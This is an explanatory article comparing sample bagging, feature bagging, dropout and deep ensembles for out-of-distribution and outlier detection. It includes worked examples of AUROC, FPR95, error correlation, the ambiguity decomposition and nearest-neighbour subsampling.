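# Ensemble diversity for out-of-distribution detection: sample bagging, feature bagging and dropout compared

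## How does an ensemble detect inputs unlike its training data?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input does not resemble a machine-learning model's training data. Most models return an answer for any input unless a separate check stops them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that labels a selfie as a dish. One such check is to train an ensemble, which is a set of models whose outputs are examined together. An ensemble can detect unfamiliar inputs that a single model would miss, but only if its models differ in the right way, and engineers have several easy ways to make them differ.

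### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An in-distribution input comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. An OOD input may belong to a class that the training data lacked (semantic shift) or to a familiar class whose appearance has changed (covariate shift). Whether a covariate shift should be flagged depends on what the model is for. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of benchmark tests, counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because a dog classifier should still recognise it. Yang and colleagues point out that a hospital might prefer a model that rejects any scan that differs from its training data.

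Industrial faults are a less clear-cut case. In *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough for the Detection and Diagnosis*, Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on sensor readings from a large cooling machine during normal running and severe faults. They then tested the classifiers on intermediate-severity faults of the same kinds, which are OOD because the training data contained no faults of that severity.

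Zhang and colleagues also formally define a distribution as OOD if, roughly, almost all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. Photographs of cars easily meet this condition for a classifier of animals. The mildest faults barely meet it, if at all, because their readings are close to normal ones, and no detector can perfectly separate distributions that overlap. Detection difficulty therefore varies widely, and benchmark designers distinguish near-OOD inputs, such as photographs of objects from new categories, from far-OOD inputs, such as images of digits shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

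Statisticians were looking for unusual data points decades before the term "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" appeared, and the older terms are still in use. Some researchers treat "anomaly", "outlier" and "OOD input" as synonyms, but Yang and colleagues distinguish them by task. Anomaly detection treats all normal data as a single group, even if they contain several classes. OOD detection usually accompanies a classifier, which must still classify familiar inputs correctly. Outlier detection normally has no separate training stage, and the analyst looks for points that differ from the majority within one contaminated dataset.

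An outlier may be a rare draw from the same distribution as the rest of the data, as Li, Lu and colleagues note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). For example, a man who is 2.10 metres tall is an outlier in a table of heights, but he doesn't belong to a different population. Outlier detection and out-of-distribution detection still overlap in their methods and experiments. A common way to test an outlier detector is to take one class of a labelled dataset as the normal majority, mix in a few examples of other classes, hide the labels from the detector, and see whether it finds those examples.

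### Two settings: classifiers and unsupervised detectors

The evidence on ensembles comes from two rather different settings, and a result from one does not automatically carry over to the other.

A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples and outputs a probability for each class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the highest of these probabilities to measure how familiar an input is. A lower value makes the input more suspicious. The classifier already computes these probabilities, so detection adds almost no computation. For a fault classifier, the natural warning signal is the probability of a fault.

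The probabilities are unreliable if taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But real digits tended to get even higher confidence, so ranking the inputs by confidence separated digits from noise fairly well. Detection depends on whether OOD inputs score differently from familiar ones, and they can do so even when the probabilities themselves are badly wrong.

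Li and colleagues object that even the ranking is based on the wrong quantity, because a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits, not whether the input comes from outside the training distribution. A model trained only to tell trucks from cars may label a dog "truck" with high confidence if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Conversely, an ordinary photograph with several objects can leave the classifier uncertain between labels. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. At these thresholds, scores based on class probabilities and related outputs let through more than 60% of the OOD images on average. The objection also applies to ensembles of classifiers and is a good reason not to expect too much of them.

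Without labels, an unsupervised detector scores each point by its position among the others. The simplest version measures distance. A k-nearest-neighbour detector scores a point by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) analyses a variant that uses the average distance to the k nearest neighbours.

Distance alone is an unreliable way to identify outliers when density varies across the data, because a gap that is normal in a sparse region is unusual beside a tight cluster. The local outlier factor corrects for this by dividing the average density around a point's neighbours by the density around the point itself. A value near 1 means the point is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a value of about 2 means its surroundings are half as dense as theirs. No cut-off works for every dataset, since 2 may be unremarkable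 in one where 1.1 is suspicious in another.

These detectors compare an input with the data directly. A classifier's probabilities contain no such comparison.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Detectors in both settings have the same final step. The detector computes a score $S(x)$ for the input $x$, with higher values meaning "less familiar", and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. It can go wrong in two ways:

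- The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that set off the alarm, $P(S(x) > t \mid x \text{ in-distribution})$.
- The false negative rate is the share of OOD inputs that pass without one, $P(S(x) \le t \mid x \text{ OOD})$. One minus this is the true positive rate, the share that the detector catches.

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. Suppose four normal inputs score 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, and three faults score 0.04, 0.40 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.35 gives no false alarms but misses one of the three faults. A threshold of 0.03 catches every fault but also flags two of the four normal inputs.

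Accuracy is a bad summary of such trade-offs, because if 99 inputs in 100 are normal, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. Researchers mostly report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, with ties counting half. In the example, the fault scores higher in ten of the twelve pairs of one fault and one normal input, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1.

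An operator, though, has to pick one threshold, and a detector with a good AUROC can still do poorly at that threshold. A second measure, FPR@95, is the false positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Lower is better. With only three faults, catching 95% means catching all of them, so the FPR@95 in the example is 50%. That is entirely due to the one fault that scored 0.04, which shows how much FPR@95 depends on the hardest OOD inputs.

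Papers compute FPR95 in two ways, so their figures may not be comparable. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, as in the definition just given. Li and colleagues instead fix the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and report the share of OOD inputs that it wrongly accepts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also calls this second quantity FPR95, and mentions that other studies use the first. In the example, the second version requires accepting all four normal inputs, so the threshold rises to 0.30 and the detector misses one of the three faults. The same scores therefore give 50% under the first version and 33% under the second. The AUROC is the same for both.

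Both measures need OOD examples. Researchers can supply these in a test, but an engineer setting up a detector usually has only normal data. Jin and colleagues borrow a method from radar called the constant false alarm rate. One chooses a tolerable false positive rate, say 1%, and sets the threshold so that 1% of the normal training examples would trigger the alarm. This method doesn't control the false negative rate, and the actual false positive rate may differ from 1% if new normal inputs differ somewhat from the training examples.

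### Ensembles and their members

Each model in an ensemble, called a member, processes the same input and produces a set of class probabilities in the supervised setting or an outlier score in the unsupervised setting. The detector then combines the members' outputs into a single score.

Members that were exact copies of each other would add nothing, so something has to make them differ. Three sources of diversity recur in the research:

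- Sample bagging trains each member on a random selection of the training examples.
- Feature bagging trains each member on a random subset of the input features, for instance on ten of a machine's sixteen sensor readings.
- A dropout ensemble uses one trained network many times over, with a different random set of its internal units switched off on each run.

A simpler option for neural networks, and the usual standard of comparison, is the deep ensemble. Its networks have the same design and are trained separately on the same data, differing only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the examples. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty. They averaged the networks' class probabilities and recommended five networks as a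 default. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one, so much of dropout's appeal is that it needs only one training run.

Deep ensembles and dropout ensembles do not measure how far an input lies from the training data. They reveal an unfamiliar input only if their members happen to respond to it differently, and one has to check by experiment whether they do. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, which compares such methods on engineering simulations.

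### An example with five members

Suppose five classifiers have been trained to distinguish normal operation from severe faults, and each estimates the probability that a reading comes from a faulty machine. We give them two new readings, one that resembles the normal training data and one from a mild fault unlike anything in training.

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
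| Member 2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Member 3 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Member 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Member 5 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.006 | 0.32 |

The standard deviation measures the spread of the members' outputs. For the unfamiliar input, the differences from the mean are 0.50, −0.30, 0.20, −0.35 and −0.05. Their squares average 0.101, and the square root of that is 0.32. (Some authors, Tangsali and colleagues among them, divide by one less than the number of members, which would give 0.36.)

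If the engineer sets a threshold from normal data, as Jin and colleagues do, and it comes out at 0.08 for the mean, the familiar input passes with a score of 0.02 and the unfamiliar one raises the alarm with 0.40. A threshold of 0.08 on the standard deviation would work just as well, since the familiar input scores 0.006 and the unfamiliar one 0.32. Relying on a single classifier would have been riskier, because an engineer who had trained only member 4 would have seen a score of 0.05 for the unfamiliar input and missed the fault.

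Detection depends as much on the threshold as on the ensemble. Many classifiers pick the more probable class, which means a threshold of 0.5 when there are two classes. With that threshold, the ensemble does not flag the input, because its mean is only 0.40. A majority vote would not flag it either, because three of the five members predict "normal".

The mean and the spread can also give different results, and researchers disagree about which makes the better score. If all five members had output 0.40 for the mild fault, the mean would still have flagged it, but the spread would have been zero. If all five had output 0.02, neither would have flagged it.

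## Why should differences between members help?

There are two separate arguments for wanting an ensemble's members to differ. The disagreement argument is that training data constrain the members' outputs only where data exist, so a wide spread in those outputs signals an unfamiliar input. The averaging argument is that each member is an imperfect detector, and taking the mean cancels the errors that the members do not share. Xia and Bouganis (2022) contrast the two in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and either can hold where the other fails. If only the averaging argument holds, the spread is useless as a score, and diversity helps only by making the mean more accurate.

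### Disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity

Suppose an ensemble is trained to detect industrial faults. Severity runs from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe), but the training data contain only those two extremes. Any boundary between 0 and 4 separates the training data perfectly, so the data do not determine where each member puts it. Five members might put it at 1.3, 1.7, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.1. They all agree about severities 0 and 4, but at severity 2, two report a fault and three do not. Their disagreement is a sign that the input is unlike anything in training.

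At severity 1, however, all five members make the same mistake and classify the input as normal operation. Members disagree only if their boundaries fall on both sides of the input, and allowing them to differ does not guarantee this. Jin and colleagues, who use a similar picture to explain their fault detectors, found that disagreement was less useful for the mildest faults.

The argument works almost perfectly for one type of model, the Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions, and one can think of it as an infinitely large ensemble in which functions that fit the data better get more weight. A formula known as the kernel determines how far the influence of each training point reaches. With the common RBF (radial basis function) kernel, the influence fades with distance. For a single noise-free training point and an initial variance of 1, the variance of the functions'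 values at distance $d$ from that point is

$$1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2},$$

where $\ell$ is a length scale that the modeller chooses. The variance is 0.01 at a tenth of the length scale, 0.63 at one length scale and practically 1 at three. With many training points, it is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the density of the training data, as D'Angelo and Henning (2021) explain in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. Disagreement is then a direct measure of unfamiliarity.

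Their main point, though, is that nothing guarantees this. It requires the functions that remain plausible after training to agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD ones, but they may not do so. Suppose there are only two candidate functions, and they differ on every input. A few observations can eliminate one, leaving no disagreement even in regions where the model has seen no data.

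Ordinary neural networks can also break the condition. D'Angelo and Henning studied networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, in the theoretical limit of infinitely many units, where they could calculate the disagreement exactly. The disagreement did not follow the density of the data. In a test on handwritten digits, the most uncertain digit had a much higher variance than the least uncertain picture of clothing. This comparison uses only the extremes of the two groups, so it shows that they overlap but does not show that the variance is useless.

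Good prior knowledge can even remove the disagreement that signals unfamiliar inputs. When D'Angelo and Henning fitted data with a repeating pattern, a periodic kernel cut the squared error on test data from 0.029 to 0.014. But the plausible functions then also agreed far beyond the data, because they all continued the same wave.

The members of a deep ensemble are often too alike. In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) trained small networks from different random starting weights on two-dimensional data and got very similar classifiers. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports the same problem in networks that process data about linked objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, disagreement between the classifiers rarely exceeded 0.1. The members also continued to agree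 under covariate shift, where their errors grew. Tangsali and colleagues therefore warn that low disagreement may mean only that the members share a mistake.

Disagreement is also low when every member is uncertain. Many researchers measure disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the members' probabilities. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for two classes it runs from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for a 50:50 one. If two members put the probability of a fault at 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If they put it at 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the average is the same but the mutual information is only 0.03 bits.

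Members therefore have to make confident predictions to disagree strongly. Xia and Bouganis found that for many OOD photographs, all their networks' predictions were uncertain, which is why disagreement worked less well as a detection signal in their tests than a single network's uncertainty.

### Disagreement on normal inputs

Detection also requires the members to disagree more on OOD inputs than on normal ones. Disagreement on normal inputs causes false alarms. A training method that increases disagreement by the same amount on every input doesn't improve detection, because the threshold then has to rise by that amount too.

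Țifrea and colleagues designed a method around this condition. It takes a trained classifier and an unlabelled batch of images, some from familiar classes and some from new ones. It makes several copies of the classifier and trains each to give the whole batch a different arbitrary label, while keeping the correct labels on the original training data. A copy quickly learns its arbitrary label for the new classes because nothing in the training data contradicts it. It takes longer to learn the label for most familiar images because the label conflicts with the correct labels on similar training images. If training stops at the right moment, the copies disagree on the new classes but still agree on the familiar ones. Without early stopping, they also disagree on familiar images, and the false positive rate is high.

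The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, treating five classes as familiar and five as new. It reached an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.80 for an ordinary deep ensemble. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because only the new method had unlabelled examples of the new classes. Sample bagging, feature bagging and dropout don't use such examples. They change the members at random, so whether the extra disagreement falls mainly on OOD inputs depends on the data and the model.

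Higher average disagreement on OOD inputs does not guarantee good detection, because the scores for OOD and familiar inputs may still overlap. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), five networks trained on intensive-care records had to recognise newborns as OOD. The variance of their outputs was on average 2.72 times as high for newborns as for the familiar patients, while mutual information was only 2.32 times as high. Yet the two measures had almost the same AUROC, 0.750 for variance and 0.752 for mutual information. The larger ratio did not improve detection because the variance scores were also more spread out within each group.

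The choice of disagreement measure can affect how well an ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares three measures with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably. One of the others gave a weaker signal because it was zero whenever the members chose the same class, however much their probabilities differed.

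### Averaging out errors that members do not share

Xia and Bouganis treat detection as classification into two classes, in-distribution and OOD. Each member sometimes gives a familiar input a high score or an unfamiliar input a low one. If the members make these errors on different inputs, the errors offset each other in the average. This argument does not require the members to behave in any special way far from the data. Rayana, Zhong and Akoglu (2016), in *Sequential Ensemble Learning for Outlier Detection*, apply the same reasoning to unsupervised detectors. The points have true labels (outlier or not) even if the analyst cannot see them, so the usual theory of classification error still applies.

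How much averaging helps depends on the error correlation. Suppose each of $K$ members gives an input the ideal score plus an error $e_k$. The errors have mean zero and variance $s^2$, and any two of them have correlation $r$, so their covariance is $r s^2$. The variance of the sum of the errors is the sum of $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances. Dividing the sum by $K$ to get the average divides its variance by $K^2$:

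$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{K^2}\left[K s^2 + K(K-1)\, r s^2\right] = r s^2 + \frac{(1-r)s^2}{K}.$$

*Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) credits this formula to Hastie and colleagues and uses it to explain why an ensemble of decision trees should be both large and diverse. With $s^2 = 0.04$, the variance of the average is as follows:

| Number of members | r = 0.9 | r = 0.3 |
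|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 5 | 0.0368 | 0.0176 |
| 25 | 0.0362 | 0.0131 |
| 100 | 0.0360 | 0.0123 |
| Limit | 0.0360 | 0.0120 |

Five members with a correlation of 0.3 do better than any number of members with a correlation of 0.9.

More members cannot remove the term $r s^2$ because part of the error is common to all of them. Each member's error can be treated as the sum of a shared part, with variance $r s^2$, and a private part, with variance $(1-r)s^2$. The private parts tend to cancel when averaged because some are positive and others negative. The shared part remains because averaging identical values does not change them. Much of it comes from the training data. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) derives the same kind of formula for ensembles of decision trees, where the covariance arises because the trees learn from one dataset and the same observation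 can affect many of them. A misleading dataset therefore causes errors in all the trees.

The effect on detection can be large. Suppose the ideal score is 0.1 for normal inputs and 0.4 for faults, and the errors are normally distributed and independent from one input to the next. A single member with $s^2 = 0.04$ then has an AUROC of 0.86. Averaging 25 such members raises the AUROC to only 0.87 if the correlation between them is 0.9, but to 0.97 if it is 0.3.

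This calculation assumes that the errors average to zero, and for unfamiliar inputs they may not. If all members underestimate mild faults because none has seen one, the ensemble underestimates them by the same amount on average. Statisticians call this systematic error bias. *When do Random Forests work?* (2025) includes a derivation showing that an ensemble of trees has the same bias as any one of its trees. A bias that is equal on all inputs does not harm a detector, because the threshold can shift by the same amount. But if the bias lowers only the scores of mild faults, it brings them closer to normal scores, and adding members does not correct it.

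The correlation between members' errors is also hard to know in advance. An engineer can measure it on normal data and known faults, but members that make different errors there may still make the same error on an unknown kind of fault. *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies* (Jin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) mentions a practical difficulty with combining unsupervised detectors. The detectors' scores often have no upper limit and may be on different scales, so a plain average favours whichever detectors produce the largest numbers.

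### Diversity and the accuracy of the members

The variance formula seems to recommend making the members as different as possible. But a change that lowers the correlation often makes each member worse, and the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994, shows how the two effects combine. Let $q_1, \dots, q_K$ be the members' outputs for an input, $\bar q$ their mean and $y$ the correct answer. Then

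$$(\bar q - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(q_k - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(q_k - \bar q)^2.$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. This follows from writing $q_k - y$ as $(q_k - \bar q) + (\bar q - y)$, squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross terms vanish because the deviations from the mean add up to zero.

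The five classifiers in the earlier example gave the mild fault probabilities of 0.90, 0.10, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35. The correct answer is 1, so their squared errors average 0.461. The spread of the probabilities around their mean, 0.40, is 0.101. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 0.461 − 0.101 = 0.360, which matches the direct calculation, (0.40 − 1)². Because the spread is never negative, the ensemble's squared error can never exceed its members' average. The best member can still beat the ensemble, as it does here with a squared error of 0.01.

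Five identical members that output 0.40 would also have a squared error of 0.360. They would have no diversity, but each would be more accurate than the average member of the diverse ensemble. More diversity lowers the ensemble's error only if the members' average error stays the same or rises by less than the spread does. Suppose an engineer gives each member fewer sensor readings, and the spread rises from 0.02 to 0.06. If the members' average squared error rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the ensemble's error rises from 0.08 to 0.10.

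Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend the decomposition to many other measures of error. Leaving aside noise in the labels, they prove that

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}.$$

Bias here is the error of a member's typical prediction over many possible training runs, variance is how much its predictions change from run to run, and diversity is the expected spread among the members. The result holds for cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, if the ensemble combines its members' probabilities with a normalised geometric mean. With the ordinary mean, the ensemble's cross-entropy is still never worse than the members' average, but the size of the gain depends on the correct label.

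Majority voting has no such guarantee. In the example, 60% of the members are wrong, so the vote is certain to be wrong and does worse on that input than a member picked at random.

For members of the same family, such as networks with the same design, Wood and colleagues also prove that diversity cannot exceed the average variance, so raising diversity above that limit requires less stable members. In their experiments on classifying handwritten digits, small networks with 20 hidden units each were more diverse than larger ones with 100, but the ensemble of larger networks did better because its members had much lower bias and variance.

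They also compared ordinary bagged trees with random forests, in which each split can use only a random selection of features. The forest did worse with few trees and better with many. The variance formula shows how this can happen. Averaging members with an error variance of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.3 gives a higher error variance than averaging members with a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.9 when there are only one or two members, but a lower one from three members upwards. Restricting the features can also increase bias, as *When do Random Forests work?* explains, because a tree that cannot consider every split may miss a good one.

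Some members are so weak that removing them would improve the ensemble. Jin and colleagues examined two ensembles of 64 fault classifiers, one of trees and one of neural networks. Every member with error rates below 2% on the training distribution detected more of the mildest faults than the full ensemble did. They concluded that excluding the poor members would have improved detection. Labelled data makes it possible to identify those members, but an unsupervised detector has no labels. Rayana and colleagues try to solve this by estimating each detector's error from how often pairs of detectors agree, then giving the less reliable detectors less weight.

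Whether differences between members help depends on the size of the members. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) studied nearly 600 ensembles and found that training networks to disagree helped ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones.

The two arguments also conflict for large networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement shrinks as networks grow, and suggests that a large network acts like an ensemble of smaller ones. In the example with $s^2 = 0.04$ and $r = 0.3$, the private part of each member's error has a variance of 0.028. If every member were itself the average of 25 such models, that variance would fall to about 0.001. Each member would be more accurate because most private errors would cancel inside it, but a detector that relies on disagreement would have almost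 none to measure.

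## How does sample bagging make members differ?

Sample bagging gives every member the same learning method but different training data. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, introduced the best-known version, whose name is short for "bootstrap aggregating". For an ensemble of $K$ members and a dataset of $n$ examples, it works as follows:

1. Draw $n$ examples at random with replacement, so that an example may turn up several times or not at all. The result is a bootstrap sample.
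2. Train a model on this sample in the usual way.
3. Repeat both steps with a fresh sample each time until there are $K$ models.
4. Run all $K$ models on each new input and average their outputs, or take a majority vote if they output classes.

Subsampling changes only the first step. The engineer draws a chosen fraction $f$ of the dataset, say 10%, without replacement, so no example repeats.

Unsupervised detectors usually score the same points they learn from, so if each member scored only its own subsample, many points would get scores from just a few members, or from none. Zimek, Gaudet and colleagues (2013), in *Subsampling for Efficient and Effective Unsupervised Outlier Detection Ensembles*, therefore have every member score every point, but look for the point's neighbours only in that member's subsample. This also makes each member faster, because finding neighbours for $n$ points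 among all $n$ takes about $n^2$ distance calculations, and a 10% subsample needs a tenth of that. Ten such members need about as many calculations as one detector on the full data, and 25 members need about 2.5 times as many.

Repeated points in bootstrap samples cause problems for these detectors. A point that occurs three times in a sample has two neighbours at distance zero, so it seems to lie in a dense cluster even if it is an outlier.

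### How much data do two members share?

A single draw misses a given example with probability $1 - 1/n$. The draws in a bootstrap sample are independent, so all $n$ of them miss it with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.368.$$

A bootstrap sample contains about 63.2% of the distinct examples in the training set. This approximation is good even for small datasets, as the exact figure for ten examples is 65.1%. Repeats fill the remaining places in the sample. About 37% of the training examples appear once, 18% twice and 8% three or more times.

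Two members trained on bootstrap samples have about 40% of the dataset in common, because an example appears in each sample with probability 0.632 and in both with probability 0.632², or about 0.40. Two subsamples of fraction $f$ have about $f^2$ of the dataset in common, which is 25% for half-size subsamples and 1% for 10% subsamples.

When samples overlap less, members' errors are usually less correlated, but smaller samples also tend to make each member less accurate. Breiman tried bootstrap samples twice the size of the dataset, which leave out only 14% of the examples, but the ensembles were no more accurate than with samples the size of the dataset.

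Even members that share no examples depend on the same dataset. If a sensor was badly calibrated during data collection, every subsample contains the same error. Ideally, each member would learn from its own independently collected dataset. Breiman presents bagging as an imitation of this that resamples the only dataset available. The benefit of extra members also shrinks quickly. On one simulated problem, a single decision tree misclassified 29.1% of test cases. Ten bagged trees misclassified 21.8%, 25 trees 19.4%, and both 50 and 100 trees 19.3%. No classifier could get below 14%, so bagging removed about two-thirds of the avoidable error, and nearly all of that gain came from the first 25 trees.

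### Stable and unstable learners

Training members on different data makes them differ only if the learning method is sensitive to changes in the data. Breiman calls a method unstable if small changes in the data can produce large changes in the model.

Sample bagging can make deep decision trees differ from one another. A tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions about single features, such as "Is the oil temperature above 40 degrees?" At each step, the training algorithm picks the question that best separates the classes. Suppose that on the full dataset the best question about sensor A puts 12 examples on the wrong side and the best question about sensor B puts 13. A bootstrap sample can easily reverse that order. A tree that starts with sensor B then sends different examples down each branch, which changes the later questions too. A deep tree may also keep splitting until some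 end points (leaves) hold a single training example, and 37% of bootstrap samples do not contain that example.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, is much more stable. A bootstrap member lacks that example 37% of the time and uses the next closest, which often has the same label. With two classes, the majority vote can change only if the closest example is missing from at least half of the bootstrap samples. With 100 samples, this has a probability below 1%.

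Breiman's tests show the contrast clearly. These are some of the percentages of test cases misclassified:

| Dataset | One tree | 50 bagged trees | One nearest-neighbour classifier | 100 bagged nearest-neighbour classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated waveforms | 29.1 | 19.3 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Radar signals | 11.2 | 7.9 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Types of glass | 30.4 | 23.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 23.9 | 29.3 | 29.3 |

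Bagging reduced the error rate of classification trees on all eleven datasets tested, by between 6% and 77%. It left the error rate of nearest-neighbour classifiers unchanged to one decimal place on all six datasets tested.

Bagging can make a stable method slightly worse. Breiman simulated datasets of 60 observations and 30 variables and fitted linear regressions that used only some of the variables. When a regression used few variables, the selection changed a lot from one bootstrap sample to the next, and averaging often helped. Regressions that used most of the variables were stable, and bagging increased their prediction errors because resampling discarded some information and averaging had little instability to remove.

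These results all concern accuracy on familiar inputs. Detection by disagreement requires the members to differ where there are no training data, and even with an unstable learner they may not. The classifier trained only on normal operation and severe faults is an example. A decision tree typically puts its threshold halfway between the two nearest examples of different classes. If the highest normal values of a sensor are 0.48 and 0.50, and the lowest values for severe faults are 3.50 and 3.53, a tree trained on all the data puts the threshold at 2.00. A tree whose sample lacks both 0.50 and 3.50 puts it at 2.005. Practically all the members will therefore classify a reading of 1.5 as normal, although nothing in the training data resembles it.

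With several sensors, bagged trees can still disagree about a mild fault if some split on sensor A and others on sensor B, because the fault may have crossed the halfway point on only one of them. But if one sensor separates the classes clearly better than the rest, nearly every bootstrap sample will produce a tree that splits on it. According to Breiman, neural networks are also unstable, but their random starting weights make them differ even without resampling.

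### Do nearest-neighbour detectors benefit from small subsamples?

Zimek and colleagues argue that nearest-neighbour outlier detectors can gain a lot from sample bagging, even though their stability would seem to make them poor candidates for it. They also argue that even a single detector can improve when it uses only a small part of the data. Their argument starts from the expected distance between a point and its $k$-th nearest neighbour.

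Suppose $n$ points are spread evenly in a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $R$. A smaller ball of radius $\rho$ inside it takes up a fraction $(\rho/R)^d$ of the volume, so it contains about $n(\rho/R)^d$ points. The $k$-th neighbour lies roughly where this number reaches $k$. Solving for $\rho$ gives

$$E[d_k] \approx R\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

If an analyst keeps a random fraction $f$ of the data, $n$ becomes $fn$, and the expected distance grows by a factor of $f^{-1/d}$. This factor is the same in dense and sparse regions. Zimek and colleagues illustrate the effect with two regions of radius 1 in two dimensions and with $k = 5$:

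| | Dense region (1,000 points) | Sparse region (100 points) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 0.071 | 0.224 | 0.153 | 3.16 |
| 10% of the data | 0.224 | 0.707 | 0.483 | 3.16 |

They note that the ratio stays constant but argue that the wider absolute difference can make outliers, which lie in sparse regions, easier to tell from normal points.

The wider difference cannot explain the improvement. Multiplying every score by 3.16 changes neither the ranking nor the AUROC, and a threshold set from normal data would rise by the same factor. The difference also does not grow relative to the noise. A random tenth of evenly scattered points has the same kind of pattern as the full set, only magnified, so chance variation in the distances grows by the same factor as the distances. The local outlier factor is a ratio of densities, so the scaling cancels and the difference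 does not widen at all. Yet Zimek and colleagues also found improvements with this score in their experiments, so the improvements must have another cause.

One possible explanation is that $k$ is fixed. Five neighbours are 0.5% of 1,000 points but 5% of a 100-point subsample. The fifth-nearest neighbour in a 10% subsample is, on average, about the fiftieth-nearest in the full data, and the formula gives the same distance for both in the dense region ($\sqrt{5/100} = \sqrt{50/1000} = 0.224$). A detector with $k = 5$ on a 10% subsample therefore behaves much like a detector with $k = 50$ on all the data.

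Subsampling can make a large difference when outliers come in groups. If a dataset of 1,000 readings includes eight very similar faults, then with $k = 5$ and all the data, each fault's five nearest neighbours are other faults, so the distance is short and the detector misses it. A 10% subsample contains on average less than one of the eight, so the fifth neighbour is nearly always a distant normal reading, and the faults stand out. But subsampling can also cause false alarms. If 30 of the normal readings come from a rarely used operating mode, a 10% subsample keeps about three of them. The fifth neighbour of such a reading then lies in another mode, and the detector flags the reading as an outlier.

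Aggarwal and Sathe (2017), in *Variance Reduction in Outlier Ensembles*, explain subsampling in terms of bias and variance. A detector that uses fewer points has higher variance, and averaging over many subsamples reduces it. If $k$ stays fixed while the sample shrinks, the bias also changes, in a direction that is hard to predict. When the outliers form a cluster, for instance, the bias depends on the cluster's relative size. In 2015, Aggarwal and Sathe reduced $k$ in proportion to the sample, so a detector with $k = 50$ on all the data would use $k = 5$ on a tenth of it. The bias then rises only slightly as samples get smaller. They acknowledge that this rule is a heuristic and that the exact adjustment is even harder to work out for the local outlier factor.

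On this account, there is no general reason for a single detector to improve with less data. It may improve on a particular dataset because the original $k$ was too small. A fair test of subsampling should therefore compare $k = 5$ on 10% subsamples with both $k = 5$ and $k$ near 50 on the full data.

Zimek and colleagues themselves propose the other candidate, averaging. They treat each member's density estimate as the true density plus a random error. If the expected error is the same at every point, the average ranks the points correctly. The expected error can also vary somewhat between points, provided that no outlier swaps rank with a normal point. But the subsamples are drawn from one dataset, not independently from the population, so the members share part of their errors.

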